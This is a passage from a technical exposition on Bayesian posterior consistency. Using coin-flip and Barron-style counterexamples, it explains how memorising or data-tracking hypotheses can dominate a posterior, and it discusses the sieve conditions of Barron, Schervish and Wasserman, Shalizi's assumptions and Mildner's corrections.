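In the earlier examples, the learner put nearly all its belief in a single memorising hypothesis. Here, even the most probable string typically has less than 1 per cent of the belief at flip 1,000. The learner becomes increasingly certain that the flips will repeat, but never becomes certain when they will.

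Shalizi remarks that, under all the paper's assumptions and with a reasonably smooth prior, only bad luck "amounting almost to a conspiracy" could let a set of hypotheses keep much more weight than its rates justify. In this example, the family takes over without any bad luck, because the prior covers every string and so every run of the coin has strings that match it.

### What Egorov's theorem supplies

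Egorov's theorem nearly turns pointwise convergence into uniform convergence. If convergence holds for almost every member of a set with finite total weight, then for any ε > 0 one can remove members with a total weight of at most ε so that the rest converge uniformly. For the powers of x on the interval from 0 to 1, removing the numbers above 0.99 takes away one hundredth of the interval and leaves uniform convergence on the rest. Shalizi applies the theorem to hypotheses, measuring size by prior weight, and extends it to hypotheses whose rate is infinite.

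In the coin example, suppose we allow exceptions with a total prior weight of one in a thousand. Removing all strings of 500 flips or more is then enough, because they have 1/500 of the family's half of the prior. This leaves the 0.6 coin and a finite number of shorter strings. In all but about one run in a thousand, the flips have ruled out all of those strings by flip 510, which serves as their common deadline.

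But at flip 500 the removed strings typically hold about 98 per cent of the posterior weight. Egorov's theorem limits only their prior weight, and the likelihood ratio of each string that matches the record has doubled at every flip. Reducing the removed strings' prior weight to one in a million does not solve the problem, because the remaining strings are then up to 499,999 flips long and have no common deadline before about flip 500,000. The theorem guarantees a deadline for each ε but does not limit how late it falls. Shalizi's remaining assumptions, which a later section explains, provide that limit.

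Shalizi describes another way the exceptions could cause trouble. The hypotheses with the lowest rates might converge the slowest, and so keep falling among the exceptions. The well-behaved sets would then never come close to the best available rate, however small the exceptions became.

### Bad hypotheses with a good average

After t flips, the family as a whole is only ln t nats behind the fair coin. This is 0.0069 nats per flip at flip 1,000, and it tends to zero. Every member has an infinite relative entropy rate, but their average has a rate of zero, which is lower than the best single hypothesis's 0.0204. No set of hypotheses can do better than zero in the long run. Walker (2004) gives a short argument for this in *Modern Bayesian Asymptotics*. For the whole prior, the expected ratio of the integrated likelihood to the true likelihood is always 1, so exponential growth in this ratio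 becomes so improbable that it almost surely stops happening.

The average forecast does well because the strings make different errors. Half of the strings that match the data so far have heads next and half have tails, apart from the few that have just started to repeat. Each string gives its own forecast probability 1, but their average is very close to the even odds of a fair coin.

Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, study independent observations when every hypothesis may be wrong. They obtain the same kind of lower bound on the integrated likelihood as Lemma 3, and prove that a set of hypotheses loses all its posterior weight if it meets two conditions. Every member's relative entropy must exceed the lowest available by at least some fixed margin, and the set must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of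 its members. The memorising family easily meets the first condition but is not convex. Adding all the averages would bring in the one with a rate of zero, which would remove the margin. The theorem does not cover the coin example directly, because a repeating string makes later flips depend on earlier ones, but the obstacle is the same.

Walker imposes a similar requirement to get an upper bound that matches the lower bound. If one averages only over hypotheses at least a given distance from the truth, the resulting forecasts must also stay at least that distance away in the long run. (Distance is measured by relative entropy, and Walker also needs a mild condition on how much the integrated likelihood fluctuates.) Walker thinks it would be "disappointing" to find a prior in regular use that didn't meet this requirement. The memorising family violates it in an extreme way, since its members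 are infinitely far from the truth but their average is arbitrarily close. Walker attributes all the subject's mathematical complexities to the need to stop hypotheses that "track the data too closely" from dominating the posterior.

### Whether only a contrived prior behaves this way

In the coin example, the learner's prior gives no weight to the true hypothesis, that the coin is fair. If it gave that hypothesis any weight, the hypothesis's likelihood ratio would stay at 1 while the family's fell like 1/t, and the family's posterior probability would tend to zero. But hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth are not always enough to guarantee this.

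*On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (Bariletto and Walker, 2025) analyses a counterexample that Andrew Barron constructed in 1988. The observations are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Half the prior weight goes to smooth densities, with some in every small relative-entropy neighbourhood of the uniform density. The other half goes to jagged densities, each made by cutting the interval into 2N² equal pieces, picking half of them, and setting the density to 2 on those and 0 elsewhere. Each N gets a weight proportional to 1/N², divided evenly among all the ways of picking the pieces.

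A single observation refutes any given jagged density with probability one half. One that has survived n observations has a likelihood ratio of 2^n, just like a memorising string that has matched n flips. The total for the jagged half eventually stays above a constant times 1/n, while the total for the smooth half repeatedly drops below a constant times exp(−2√n). The posterior weight of the jagged densities therefore comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. This happens even though Kullback–Leibler support, the first of Schwartz's two conditions, holds.

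Bariletto and Walker argue that this failure is not a concern in practice. Barron's example is the only one they know of in which a learner with Kullback–Leibler support fails to find the true density in the Hellinger sense. Its prior works for every density in the model except the exactly uniform one. They also prove that, in a broad class of models, such a failure requires the prior weight of the hypotheses whose likelihood ratio is near exp(γn), for some fixed γ, to be repeatedly near exp(−γn). These ratios depend on the unknown true density, so Bariletto and Walker conclude that one would have to know that density to build such a prior.

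That is a good defence for a learner with Kullback–Leibler support, but a weaker one for a learner whose hypotheses are all wrong. The coin example has the same balance, with strings of likelihood ratio 2^t and prior weight close to 2^−t, and the learner achieved it simply by giving equal prior weight to all strings of the same length. The family still takes over if the coin is slightly biased, provided it lands heads with probability below about 0.55, because a fair coin then describes it better than the 0.6 coin does. Above 0.55, the learner favours the 0.6 coin instead.

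Plausible priors can also fail for reasons unrelated to memorising. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) describes a mistake that Linero came across while reviewing someone else's work. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a standard prior for an unknown distribution. It combines a first guess at the distribution with a number α, which is how many observations the guess is worth. The analyst wanted to learn α from the data, so they gave it its own prior.

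A Dirichlet process only produces distributions under which exact repeats are likely, but continuous measurements never repeat. A larger α makes repeats less likely, so every observation that isn't a repeat is further evidence for a large α. If the prior on α has an exponential tail, the inferred α grows in proportion to the amount of data, and the first guess never loses its influence. With an exponential prior of mean 1, the learner's estimate converges to a mixture of about 32 per cent first guess and 68 per cent truth. With a half-Cauchy prior, which has a heavier tail, it converges to the first guess alone, whatever the data. With a half-normal prior, which has a lighter tail than the exponential, it converges to the truth.

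## How much prior weight memorising hypotheses need

A memorising hypothesis that matches 100 flips of a fair coin multiplies its odds by 2^100, or about 10^30, so it can overcome a very small prior weight. But the learner has to assign that weight before the flips, when the hypothesis has only a 1 in 2^100 chance of matching, and on average this small chance cancels the gain. This protects the learner strongly if the true hypothesis has some prior weight, less if only hypotheses near the truth have any, and least if every hypothesis is false.

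### A limit on the average

The integrated likelihood of any set of hypotheses, relative to the truth, is the sum of each hypothesis's likelihood ratio multiplied by its prior weight. If the data come from the true process, the expected value of this sum is at most the set's prior weight.

The proof takes two lines. Let p(x) be the true probability of a record x, and let f(x) be the probability that a hypothesis gives it. Then

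expected value of f(x)/p(x) = Σ p(x) × f(x)/p(x) = Σ f(x) ≤ 1,

where the sums run over all the records that the true process can produce. Adding over the hypotheses in the set gives

expected integrated likelihood = Σ prior weight × (expected value of f(x)/p(x)) ≤ Σ prior weight.

The argument holds even when the observations are dependent and the true process is not among the learner's hypotheses. Shalizi uses the same calculation to prove a lemma for this case.

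If a hypothesis predicts one particular string of n flips with certainty, its likelihood ratio against a fair coin is 2^n if that string occurs and 0 if it does not. A fair coin produces the string with probability 2^−n, so the ratio averages 1 when the coin is fair. A learner who wants to be sure of including the string that occurs must cover all 2^n strings, which leaves each hypothesis with an average of 2^−n of the available weight. If the weight is split equally, the matching hypothesis gains exactly as much weight relative to the fair coin as the others lose.

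A few runs can account for most of the average. For example, the family of repeating strings gives length n a share of 1/(n(n+1)), divided evenly among the strings of that length. Its integrated likelihood always has an expected value of 1, yet in a typical run it falls like 1/t. After 1,000 flips, 99.9 per cent of the expected value comes from runs in which the coin has kept repeating a shorter string, for instance by landing heads every time. These runs are extremely rare, but the integrated likelihood is extremely high in them.

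The limit applies only to weights that the learner fixes in advance. It doesn't apply to Jaynes's sure-thing hypothesis, because someone writes down the string of results after seeing the flips.

Maximum likelihood avoids it too, because it picks the best-fitting hypothesis after seeing the data. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* gives an example with only one parameter, θ. The density at a point x between 0 and 1 is proportional to 1 + cos(θx), so a larger θ packs more waves into the interval. For almost any set of observations, some very large θ puts a crest close to each one. The density at a crest is close to 2, so if the true density is uniform, the best fit to n observations has a likelihood ratio near 2^n. A Bayesian learner averages over θ, and for most values of θ some observations fall near the troughs. Over a long enough range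 of θ, the average likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### When the true hypothesis has prior weight

Suppose the true hypothesis has prior weight w and the memorising hypotheses have total weight b. The true hypothesis always has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the posterior odds of the memorising hypotheses against it are their integrated likelihood divided by w. This likelihood averages at most b, so it is unlikely to be large at any one time. But the learner updates after every observation, and the integrated likelihood might still be large at some point.

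Ville's inequality, named after the French mathematician Jean Ville, rules this out. It relies on an identity that Walker (2004), in *New approaches to Bayesian consistency*, calls the key to his results. Each new observation multiplies a set's integrated likelihood by

(probability that the set's average forecast gave the observation) / (probability that the truth gave it).

Under the truth, the expected value of this factor is at most 1, whatever has happened before. The integrated likelihood therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with b and plays a game that is fair or worse. Suppose the gambler stops on first reaching some target c. No stopping rule can make such a game profitable, so the average final fortune is at most b. Every run that reaches the target contributes at least c to this average, so at most a fraction b/c of the runs can reach it. Odds of K to one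 correspond to a target of wK, which gives

probability that the odds ever reach K to one ≤ b/(wK).

If b and w are both one half, the odds in favour of the memorising hypotheses have at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100 to one. The same bound holds for any set of hypotheses, including the set of all false ones, so a learner who starts with half the weight on the truth has at most about a 1 per cent chance of ever giving it a posterior weight below 1 per cent.

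The bound is close to the true probability for memorising hypotheses. A single string with prior odds of one to a million reaches roughly even odds with the fair coin after matching the first 20 flips. This happens in one of every 1,048,576 runs, compared with a bound of one in a million. For the family of repeating strings, with b and w at one half, the chance of ever reaching odds of 100 to one is about 0.65 per cent. Most of that probability comes from runs that open with nine heads or nine tails, after which the odds that the pattern will continue are about 157 to one. A learner who took the possibility of a repeating process seriously would then have good reason to suspect one.

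The bound depends on b relative to w. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million and the repeating strings have nearly all the rest. The strings' integrated likelihood typically falls like 1/t, so the true hypothesis overtakes them only after about 1,000,000 flips.

### Barron's counterexample

A learner who spreads prior weight smoothly over all the possible biases of a coin gives no single bias any weight. Memorising hypotheses must then be compared with the hypotheses near the truth, whose integrated likelihood shrinks. Under Kullback–Leibler support it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, but Andrew Barron showed in an unpublished 1988 report that this can still be too fast for them to outweigh the memorising hypotheses. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman published the example in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* (1999), along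 with a theorem about priors that avoid this problem.

As before, the observations are uniform on [0, 1), and half the prior weight goes to jagged densities. Those in class N equal 2 on half of 2N² equal cells and 0 on the rest, so there are 2 densities for N = 1, 70 for N = 2 and 48,620 for N = 3. Each class gets a share of the jagged half proportional to 1/N², which is 61 per cent for the first class, 15 per cent for the second and 7 per cent for the third. The densities within a class have equal weight.

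The other half of the prior goes to smooth densities with a parameter θ between 0 and 1:

f(x) = exp(−θ + √(2θ) × z),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability x. If one records z instead of x, the truth is the standard normal bell curve and the hypothesis is the same curve moved to the right by √(2θ). Its relative entropy is exactly θ. The prior density of θ is proportional to exp(−1/θ), which is positive everywhere above zero, so Kullback–Leibler support holds. But it leaves very little weight close to the truth. Only about 3 parts in a million of the smooth half lie within a relative entropy of 0.1, and about 2 parts in 10^47 within 0.01.

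Each observation refutes about half of the surviving jagged densities in a class and doubles the likelihood ratio of the others. The two effects do not quite cancel, because a density has only N² chosen cells to cover the observations with. If n observations lie in n different cells, the fraction of the class that covers them all is

N²/(2N²) × (N² − 1)/(2N² − 1) × … × (N² − n + 1)/(2N² − n + 1).

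If some observations share a cell, the fraction is larger. Each factor is at least (N² − n + 1)/(2N²), and every surviving density has a likelihood ratio of 2^n, so the class's integrated likelihood is at least (1 − (n − 1)/N²)^n times its prior weight. For N ≥ n, this is at least 37 per cent of the prior weight, whatever the data. The shares of the classes from n upwards add up to a constant times 1/n, so the integrated likelihood of the jagged half never falls faster than 1/n. The same argument applies to the repeating strings, with the length of the string in place of N.

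For the smooth densities, let S be the sum of the n values of z. The likelihood ratio is exp(−nθ + √(2θ) × S). S is a random walk that returns to zero or below again and again, and whenever it is there, the prior density times the likelihood ratio is at most a constant times

exp(−(1/θ + nθ)).

A small θ has little prior weight, and a large θ has a low likelihood. The product of the two is largest at θ = 1/√n, where each contributes a factor of exp(−√n), so the integrated likelihood of the smooth half is at most a constant times exp(−2√n).

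Ignoring constants, comparing exp(−2√n) with 1/n gives odds of about five million to one in favour of the jagged densities after 100 observations. The deliberately cautious constants in the published proof guarantee only about 59,000 to one. Calculating the sums directly for S = 0 gives at least 25 to one after 10 observations, about 800 to one after 25 and about 13 million to one after 100.

The posterior weight of the jagged densities tends to 1, which is a stronger result than Barron and colleagues' conclusion that it comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. A positive S helps the smooth densities, but the law of the iterated logarithm limits how far a random walk such as S can stray from zero. In the long run S can add only about n^(1/4) to the exponent, apart from a factor that grows extremely slowly, and this is small compared with 2√n.

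The jagged densities end up with most of the posterior weight partly because the smooth half of the prior puts so little weight near the truth. If the learner instead spread the smooth half's weight evenly over the size of the shift, √(2θ), the integrated likelihood of that half would typically fall only like 1/√n, against 1/n for the jagged half. The smooth densities would then get most of the posterior weight.

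Changing how the prior treats the jagged densities can also make it safe. Walker divides the hypotheses into countably many groups of similar densities. Kullback–Leibler support is enough for consistency in Hellinger distance if, however similar the densities in each group must be, the square roots of the groups' prior weights have a finite sum. Walker remarks that Barron's class weights already break this condition, because the square root of 1/N² is 1/N, and the sum of 1/N over all N is infinite.

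### Data tracking

Schwartz proved that under Kullback–Leibler support the posterior always concentrates around the truth in the weak sense. For observations on an interval, this means that the hypotheses with most of the posterior weight give nearly the right probability to any sizeable range of values. Jagged densities with thousands of cells do this, and after 100 observations Barron's learner typically has more than half its posterior weight on densities with over 5,000 cells. Each of these gives a range such as 0.2 to 0.5 a probability close to 0.3, even though the density is zero on half of the interval.

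Walker and colleagues call the underlying phenomenon data tracking. *Contributions to the understanding of Bayesian consistency* (Lijoi, Prünster and Walker, 2004), the working paper that preceded theirs, also describes the kinds of sets on which the posterior can put its weight when this happens.

*Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* argues that this is the only way for a learner with Kullback–Leibler support to miss the true density. By Schwartz's result, the learner's posterior must gather around the truth in the weak sense, so it can go wrong only if the model contains a sequence of hypotheses that approaches the truth weakly while staying away from it in Hellinger distance. The paper calls a model sequentially identifiable at the truth if it contains no such sequence, and proves that sequential identifiability and Kullback–Leibler support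 together guarantee consistency. It also proves that the number of times the densities in any such sequence cross the true density must grow without limit.

This makes data tracking easy to rule out for many ordinary models. A mixture of five normal curves can cross another such mixture only a limited number of times, so it cannot follow the data ever more closely. Mixtures with infinitely many components can, because their curves can be arbitrarily narrow. According to the paper, failures of sequential identifiability are typical of models with infinitely many dimensions, while in models with a few parameters they are practically the modeller's own doing.

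But a model can contain data-tracking hypotheses without the posterior settling on them. The cosine family contains the uniform density at θ = 0 and comes weakly close to it again as θ grows, so the family is not sequentially identifiable at the uniform density. Even so, the posterior is consistent there under very mild conditions on the tail of the prior. Bariletto and Walker add that nobody yet knows how to construct a prior with full Kullback–Leibler support that makes this model fail.

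Repeating strings track the data in much the same sense. If a long string of fair coin flips repeats for ever from a random starting place, heads, tails and every short pattern of the two will appear with nearly the right frequency. These frequencies alone therefore make the hypothesis hard to tell from a fair coin. It fails at forecasting the next flip from past flips, because it gives one outcome probability 1.

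### What a failing prior must contain

Walker suggested in his 2004 survey that one would have to know the true density to find a prior that fails in this way. Bariletto and Walker prove theorems that formalise this suggestion. Their Theorem 2 concerns Barron's example, where every jagged density still consistent with n observations has a likelihood ratio of exactly 2^n. They prove that the posterior weight of the hypotheses with exactly this ratio comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often.

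Theorem 3 covers a wider class of models in which, for some fixed β, the total posterior weight of hypotheses with likelihood ratios above exp(βn) tends to zero as n grows. Suppose such a model has Kullback–Leibler support but its posterior fails to concentrate around the true density in Hellinger distance. Then, for some positive α, there is a positive probability that hypotheses with likelihood ratios between exp(αn) and exp(βn) hold more than some fixed share of the posterior weight infinitely often.

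The proof uses the square root of the likelihood ratio. For any density at least a given Hellinger distance from the truth, its expected value shrinks exponentially with n. If the likelihood ratios of such densities stay below exp(αn) for a small enough α, their integrated likelihood also shrinks exponentially, faster than that of the hypotheses near the truth. A density far from the truth can therefore keep its posterior weight only by fitting the data exponentially better than the truth does, as a memorising hypothesis does.

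By Theorem 4, hypotheses with likelihood ratios near exp(γn) need prior weight close to exp(−γn), where the rate γ lies between α and β. This condition must hold for infinitely many n, however narrow a range one takes around γ. With much less prior weight, these hypotheses would have negligible posterior weight compared with those near the truth. They cannot have much more, because their integrated likelihood would then grow exponentially, which the limit on its expected value rules out.

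According to Bariletto and Walker, only someone who knew the true density could meet this condition. They also explain why Barron's prior fails only when the true density is uniform. If the data come from one of the smooth densities with θ above zero, the posterior concentrates around that density, because it rises above 2 near the right-hand end of the interval and no jagged density can. For θ = 0.1, the true probability of a value above 0.962 is 9.2 per cent, but a jagged density can give it at most 7.6 per cent.

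The failure is permanent only when the truth is exactly uniform, but the learner can take a very long time to find any density close to uniform. Suppose the truth is the smooth density with θ = 0.01, which rises gently from about 0.75 to 1.3 over the middle 95 per cent of the interval. The average forecast of the jagged densities is at first uniform, so they lose only about 0.01 nats per observation. The smooth densities near the truth start dozens of nats behind in prior weight, and typically need about 5,000 observations to catch up, give or take a couple of thousand. The wait grows roughly like 1/θ², so with θ = 0.001 they need nearly 600,000.

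Building such a prior probably does not take much knowledge, either. Bariletto and Walker note that the jagged densities, averaged with their prior weights, give exactly the uniform density. Barron arranged this on purpose, but anyone who treated all the cells alike would get the same result. Similarly, treating all strings of the same length alike gives an average forecast equal to a fair coin. The condition in Theorem 4 looks very demanding when stated for individual hypotheses and their likelihood ratios, but a symmetrical prior can meet it even if nobody designed it with the truth in mind. Most learners with Kullback–Leibler support are protected because they also give reasonable weight to the neighbourhood of the truth, which Barron's prior does not.

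### Dependent data and false hypotheses

Bariletto and Walker assume independent observations, Kullback–Leibler support and likelihood ratios bounded in the sense of Theorem 3. They argue that the last assumption excludes little of importance, since the learner in Barron's example fails even with bounded ratios. But the example does not show that models with unbounded ratios are equally safe. An infinite mixture can put a very narrow, very tall spike on each observation, and their theorems do not establish how much prior weight such spikes would need.

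Coin flips always satisfy the assumption, because no hypothesis can give the record a probability above 1, so no likelihood ratio can exceed 1/p(x), which grows at the entropy rate of the process. The assumption of independence also matters less for Theorem 4 than for Theorem 3, because the argument about prior weight uses the limit on the expected value, which holds for dependent data, and a lower bound on the integrated likelihood of all the hypotheses together.

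When every hypothesis is false, the lower bound falls from nearly constant to about exp(−h*t), as Shalizi's Lemma 3 allows, where h* is the lowest relative entropy rate among the learner's hypotheses. Hypotheses with likelihood ratios near exp(γt) can then hold a lasting share of the posterior with any total prior weight between about exp(−(γ + h*)t) and exp(−γt). This range replaces the exact balance in Theorem 4, and the ratio between its ends grows exponentially with time. For a fair coin and a learner whose best single hypothesis is a coin with a heads-probability of 0.6, that ratio is about 700 million after 1,000 flips.

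Memorising hypotheses can take over for a learner in this position even if it knows nothing about the coin. The learner can divide the weight of the strings of length n equally among the n + 1 possible numbers of heads, and then equally among the strings with each number. This is a natural choice for someone who has no idea of the coin's bias, and it matches Laplace's rule of succession, the classical formula for forecasting with an unknown chance. If lengths have the same shares as before, the family's integrated likelihood typically falls like 1/t^1.5, whatever the bias, unless the coin always lands the same way. With a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time, it is about 1/28,000 after 1,000 flips, while the likelihood ratio of the 0.6 coin is about 10^−80.

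De Blasi and Walker (2013), in *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models*, found a condition on the prior that makes the posterior concentrate around the densities closest to the truth in relative entropy when the data are independent and the hypotheses are false. Shalizi doubts that conditions on the prior alone can guarantee convergence when the hypotheses are false and the data are dependent, at least with the techniques of his paper. His own assumptions restrict the prior and the data-generating process together. Without such restrictions, he writes, the learner must exclude hypotheses like the repeating strings, give them too little weight to dominate the integrated likelihood, or end up with a posterior that concentrates on them.

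Giving memorising hypotheses a small total prior weight delays their takeover but does not prevent it. When the learner gives equal weight to the 0.6 coin and to the family that treats all strings of the same length alike, the family typically overtakes the 0.6 coin after about 275 flips of a fair coin. With one millionth of the prior weight, the family overtakes after about 1,000 flips, and with one trillionth, after about 1,700. Each reduction by a factor of a million adds only about 700 flips because the 0.6 coin's integrated likelihood falls exponentially, while the family's falls only like 1/t. To prevent the takeover, the learner has to make the weight of longer strings fall exponentially with their length.

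## Limiting the weight of memorising hypotheses without excluding them

The usual way to restrain memorising hypotheses is to choose a prior in which their weight falls exponentially with the length of the string they memorise. Every string keeps some weight, so the learner can still discover a real repetition, but strings longer than the data seen so far have too little weight to dominate. How steeply the weights must fall depends on how well the learner's other hypotheses predict.

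### How fast the weights must fall

The learner in the earlier example gives half the prior weight to the 0.6 coin and half to the family of repeating strings, then observes a fair coin. After t flips, the total for the strings at least as long as the record equals their share of the family's prior weight. If strings of length n have a share of 1/(n(n+1)), this total is 1/t. If their share is proportional to exp(−βn), the total is about exp(−βt). The likelihood ratio of the 0.6 coin typically falls like exp(−0.0204t), so in the long run the coin has most of the posterior weight if β is above 0.0204, and the strings have most of it if β is below 0.0204.

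After 1,000 flips, the likelihood ratio of the 0.6 coin is typically 1.4 × 10^−9, which gives these results:

| Share of strings of length n | Total for strings at least as long as the record | Posterior weight of the family |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(n(n+1)) | 0.001 | 99.9999% |
| exponential, β = 0.01 | 4.6 × 10^−5 | 99.997% |
| exponential, β = 0.03 | 9.6 × 10^−14 | 0.007% |
| exponential, β = 0.0408 | 2.0 × 10^−18 | 0.0000001% |

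These are typical values. With β = 0.03, in about one run in fifteen the family is still ahead at flip 1,000 because the coin happened to land tails unusually often.

An exponential rule need not give a small share to strings of moderate length. With β = 0.03, it gives strings of 100 flips about fifteen times the share that 1/(n(n+1)) would. It gives a smaller share than 1/(n(n+1)) only to strings of up to five flips and to those of more than about 250.

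### A theorem for independent observations

Barron, Schervish and Wasserman proved a general result of this kind for independent observations. It uses a sieve, a growing sequence of well-behaved sets of hypotheses that in the end takes in the whole space. Their Theorem 1 assumes Kullback–Leibler support and requires, for every distance ε, a sequence of sets F_n (n is the number of observations) with two properties:

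- The prior weight outside F_n is at most c₁ exp(−c₂n), for some positive constants c₁ and c₂.
- At most exp(cn) "upper brackets" cover F_n. An upper bracket is a function that lies above all the densities it covers and has a total area of at most 1 + δ.

The constants c and δ must be small compared with ε². Barron and colleagues suggest δ = ε²/16 and c = ε²/5. For ε = 0.1, this allows 7 brackets after 1,000 observations and about 490 million after 10,000. Under these conditions, the posterior weight within Hellinger distance ε of the true density tends to 1 with probability 1.

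The proof treats the hypotheses inside and outside F_n separately. Outside F_n, the expected integrated likelihood is at most the prior weight, which is exponentially small. Inside F_n, no density can have a higher likelihood than the bracket above it. If a density is far from the truth, so is its bracket, and the probability that the bracket's likelihood ratio stays above an exponentially small level is itself exponentially small. There are few enough brackets that the sum of these probabilities is also exponentially small. Kullback–Leibler support keeps the integrated likelihood of the whole prior from shrinking exponentially, so the distant densities' share of the posterior shrinks to zero. With the brackets, the likelihood ratios of infinitely many distant densities all become small by the same sample size, which pointwise convergence does not guarantee.

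Barron and colleagues explain that the conditions target densities that jump up near each data value and down again just beside it. Such densities stay in the prior, but with so little weight that "only extremely large samples of highly clustered data" would make them probable. In Barron's counterexample, the weights of the jagged classes fall only as 1/N², far too slowly to meet the conditions.

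*Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (Choi and Ramamoorthi, 2008) shows that Walker's condition also amounts to a sieve. The condition requires the square roots of the groups' prior weights to have a finite sum, S. Number the groups from heaviest to lightest. The first j square roots are each at least as large as the jth, and together they sum to at most S, so the jth group weighs at most S²/j². Keeping the first exp(cn) groups therefore leaves out a total weight of at most 2S² exp(−cn), which is exponentially small.

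Choi and Ramamoorthi also restate a theorem of Barron's that makes exponentially small prior weights necessary in one sense. Under Kullback–Leibler support, the posterior weight of a set of hypotheses vanishes exponentially fast if and only if the set can be covered by two collections, one with exponentially small prior weight and one that a statistical test can separate from the truth with exponentially small error. A learner can be consistent even if the posterior weight vanishes more slowly, and Choi and Ramamoorthi construct an example. The learner who gives the fair coin itself some prior weight and the repeating strings shares of 1/(n(n+1)) behaves similarly, since the strings' posterior weight vanishes only like 1/t.

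### When every hypothesis is false

Shalizi adapts the argument to dependent observations and false hypotheses. Kullback–Leibler support then fails, and the integrated likelihood of the whole prior may fall like exp(−h*t), where h* is the lowest relative entropy rate available (Shalizi writes h(Θ)). Hypotheses outside the sieve must lose weight faster than this. After assuming that hypotheses with infinite rates do not have all the prior weight, Shalizi makes three further assumptions about a sequence of sets G_t:

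- Assumption 5 has three parts. The prior weight outside G_t is at most α exp(−βt), with β > 2h*. On each G_t, leaving aside hypotheses with infinite rates, the average log likelihood ratios converge uniformly. And the lowest rate within G_t tends to h*.
- Assumption 6 sets a deadline. For any margin δ, and for all large enough t, the integrated likelihood of G_t has settled by time t, meaning that its logarithm divided by the number of observations never again rises more than δ above its long-run upper limit.
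- Assumption 7 says that for any set A with positive prior weight, the lowest rate within the overlap of G_t and A tends to the lowest rate in A.

Assumption 6 supplies what Egorov's theorem lacks, a limit on how late each set may converge.

Lemma 4 deals with the hypotheses outside the sieve. Their expected integrated likelihood is at most α exp(−βt). By Markov's inequality, the chance that a positive quantity exceeds a level c is at most its expected value divided by c. Shalizi takes exp(−βt/2) as the level, so the chance of exceeding it at time t is at most

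α exp(−βt) / exp(−βt/2) = α exp(−βt/2).

These probabilities have a finite sum over all t, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability 1, the integrated likelihood exceeds the level only finitely often.

Lemma 5 divides this ceiling by the floor under the integrated likelihood of the whole prior, exp(−t(h* + ε)). The posterior weight outside the sieve is therefore eventually at most

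exp(t(h* + ε − β/2)),

which goes to zero for small ε if β > 2h*. This is the source of the requirement. For the 0.6 coin it means a β above 0.0408, twice what the direct calculation needs.

The factor of two comes from Shalizi's choice of level in Markov's inequality. If the level is exp(−bt), for any b below β, the chance that the integrated likelihood is above it after t flips is at most α exp(−(β − b)t), and the sum of these chances is still finite. Since b can be arbitrarily close to β, β > h* is enough. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (Mildner, 2026) proves a theorem with this weaker requirement. However, the guarantee comes later. With β = 0.03, b = 0.025 and α = 1, the bound allows an average of about 200 flips at which the integrated likelihood is above the level, against about 50 with β = 0.0408 and Shalizi's halving. Barron and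 colleagues halve the exponent in the same way, but this doesn't make their requirement stricter, because with h* = 0 any positive exponent is enough.

Shalizi's main convergence result, Theorem 3, is that under Assumptions 1–7, any set of hypotheses whose lowest rate exceeds h* loses all its posterior weight with probability 1. Lemma 5 covers the part of the set outside G_t. For the part inside, Shalizi argues that the posterior weight shrinks roughly like exp(−t(h − h*)), where h is the lowest rate in the set.

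### A gap in Shalizi's assumptions

Mildner set out to build on Shalizi's paper and found that its proofs of Theorems 2 to 6 do not work. Lemmas 4 and 5 are sound, and so is Theorem 1 after a small repair. The other proofs fail because Assumption 5 requires uniform convergence only of hypotheses with finite rates, so it does not control hypotheses with infinite rates, such as the exact memorising ones, within the sieve G_t.

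Mildner suspects that Theorem 3's assumptions are too weak to imply it, and the example of the 0.6 coin and the repeating strings, with shares of 1/(n(n+1)), confirms this. If every G_t contains all the hypotheses, nothing is outside the sieve and the lowest rate within it is always h*. Uniform convergence is automatic because the 0.6 coin is the only hypothesis with a finite rate. The integrated likelihood of the whole prior falls like 1/t, so its logarithm divided by t tends to zero, which satisfies Assumption 6. Assumption 7 holds trivially. Theorem 3 therefore implies that the strings lose all their posterior weight, but their weight tends to 1.

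Assumption 6 does not rule this out, because it compares the integrated likelihood with its long-run limit, here zero, when the proof needs that limit to be −h*. In Lemma 10, Shalizi tries to handle infinite rates separately by using Egorov's theorem to confine the slow hypotheses to sets of exponentially small prior weight. Mildner objects that the theorem does not guarantee that these sets shrink at any particular rate. In the coin example, excluding only exp(−0.0408t) of the prior weight at flip 500 would still leave in strings of up to several hundred million flips, and those that match the record have not begun to fail.

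Mildner's replacement theorem closes the gap. In its simplest form, it requires every hypothesis in G_t to have, by time t, an average log likelihood ratio no higher than minus its rate, apart from a margin that tends to zero. Rates are capped at a ceiling, which can be any number above h*. A string meets this condition only after a flip contradicts it. At flip 1,000, the chance that any string of up to 970 flips still matches is about two in a billion, so G_t can include nearly all the strings shorter than the record. The rest must have exponentially small prior weight, with an exponent above h*. For the 0.6 coin, this gives a threshold of 0.0204, the same as the direct calculation.

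Mildner also shows that Assumption 7 and the third part of Assumption 5 are unnecessary. The hypotheses whose rates are within a small margin of the lowest rate in A together have positive prior weight, so once the weight outside G_t falls below theirs, G_t must contain some of them. This answers Shalizi's worry that the best hypotheses might always be the slowest to converge and so keep falling outside the sieve.

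Mildner gives a counterexample to Theorem 6, which concerns the speed of convergence. A coin is fair, and the learner's prior covers heads-probabilities θ from 1/4 to 3/4 with a density proportional to exp(−|θ − 1/2|^−m), for some m above 2. This prior gives every interval around 1/2 some weight, but gives narrow ones extremely little. With m = 4, Theorem 6 implies that after 10,000 flips the posterior should lie within about 0.07 of 1/2, up to a constant. Instead it is near 0.29 or 0.71, and after a million flips it is still near 0.40 or 0.60. The learner converges, but much more slowly than the theorem implies. Fast convergence therefore also requires enough prior weight near the best hypotheses, which a sieve does not provide.

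### The prior as a deliberate bias

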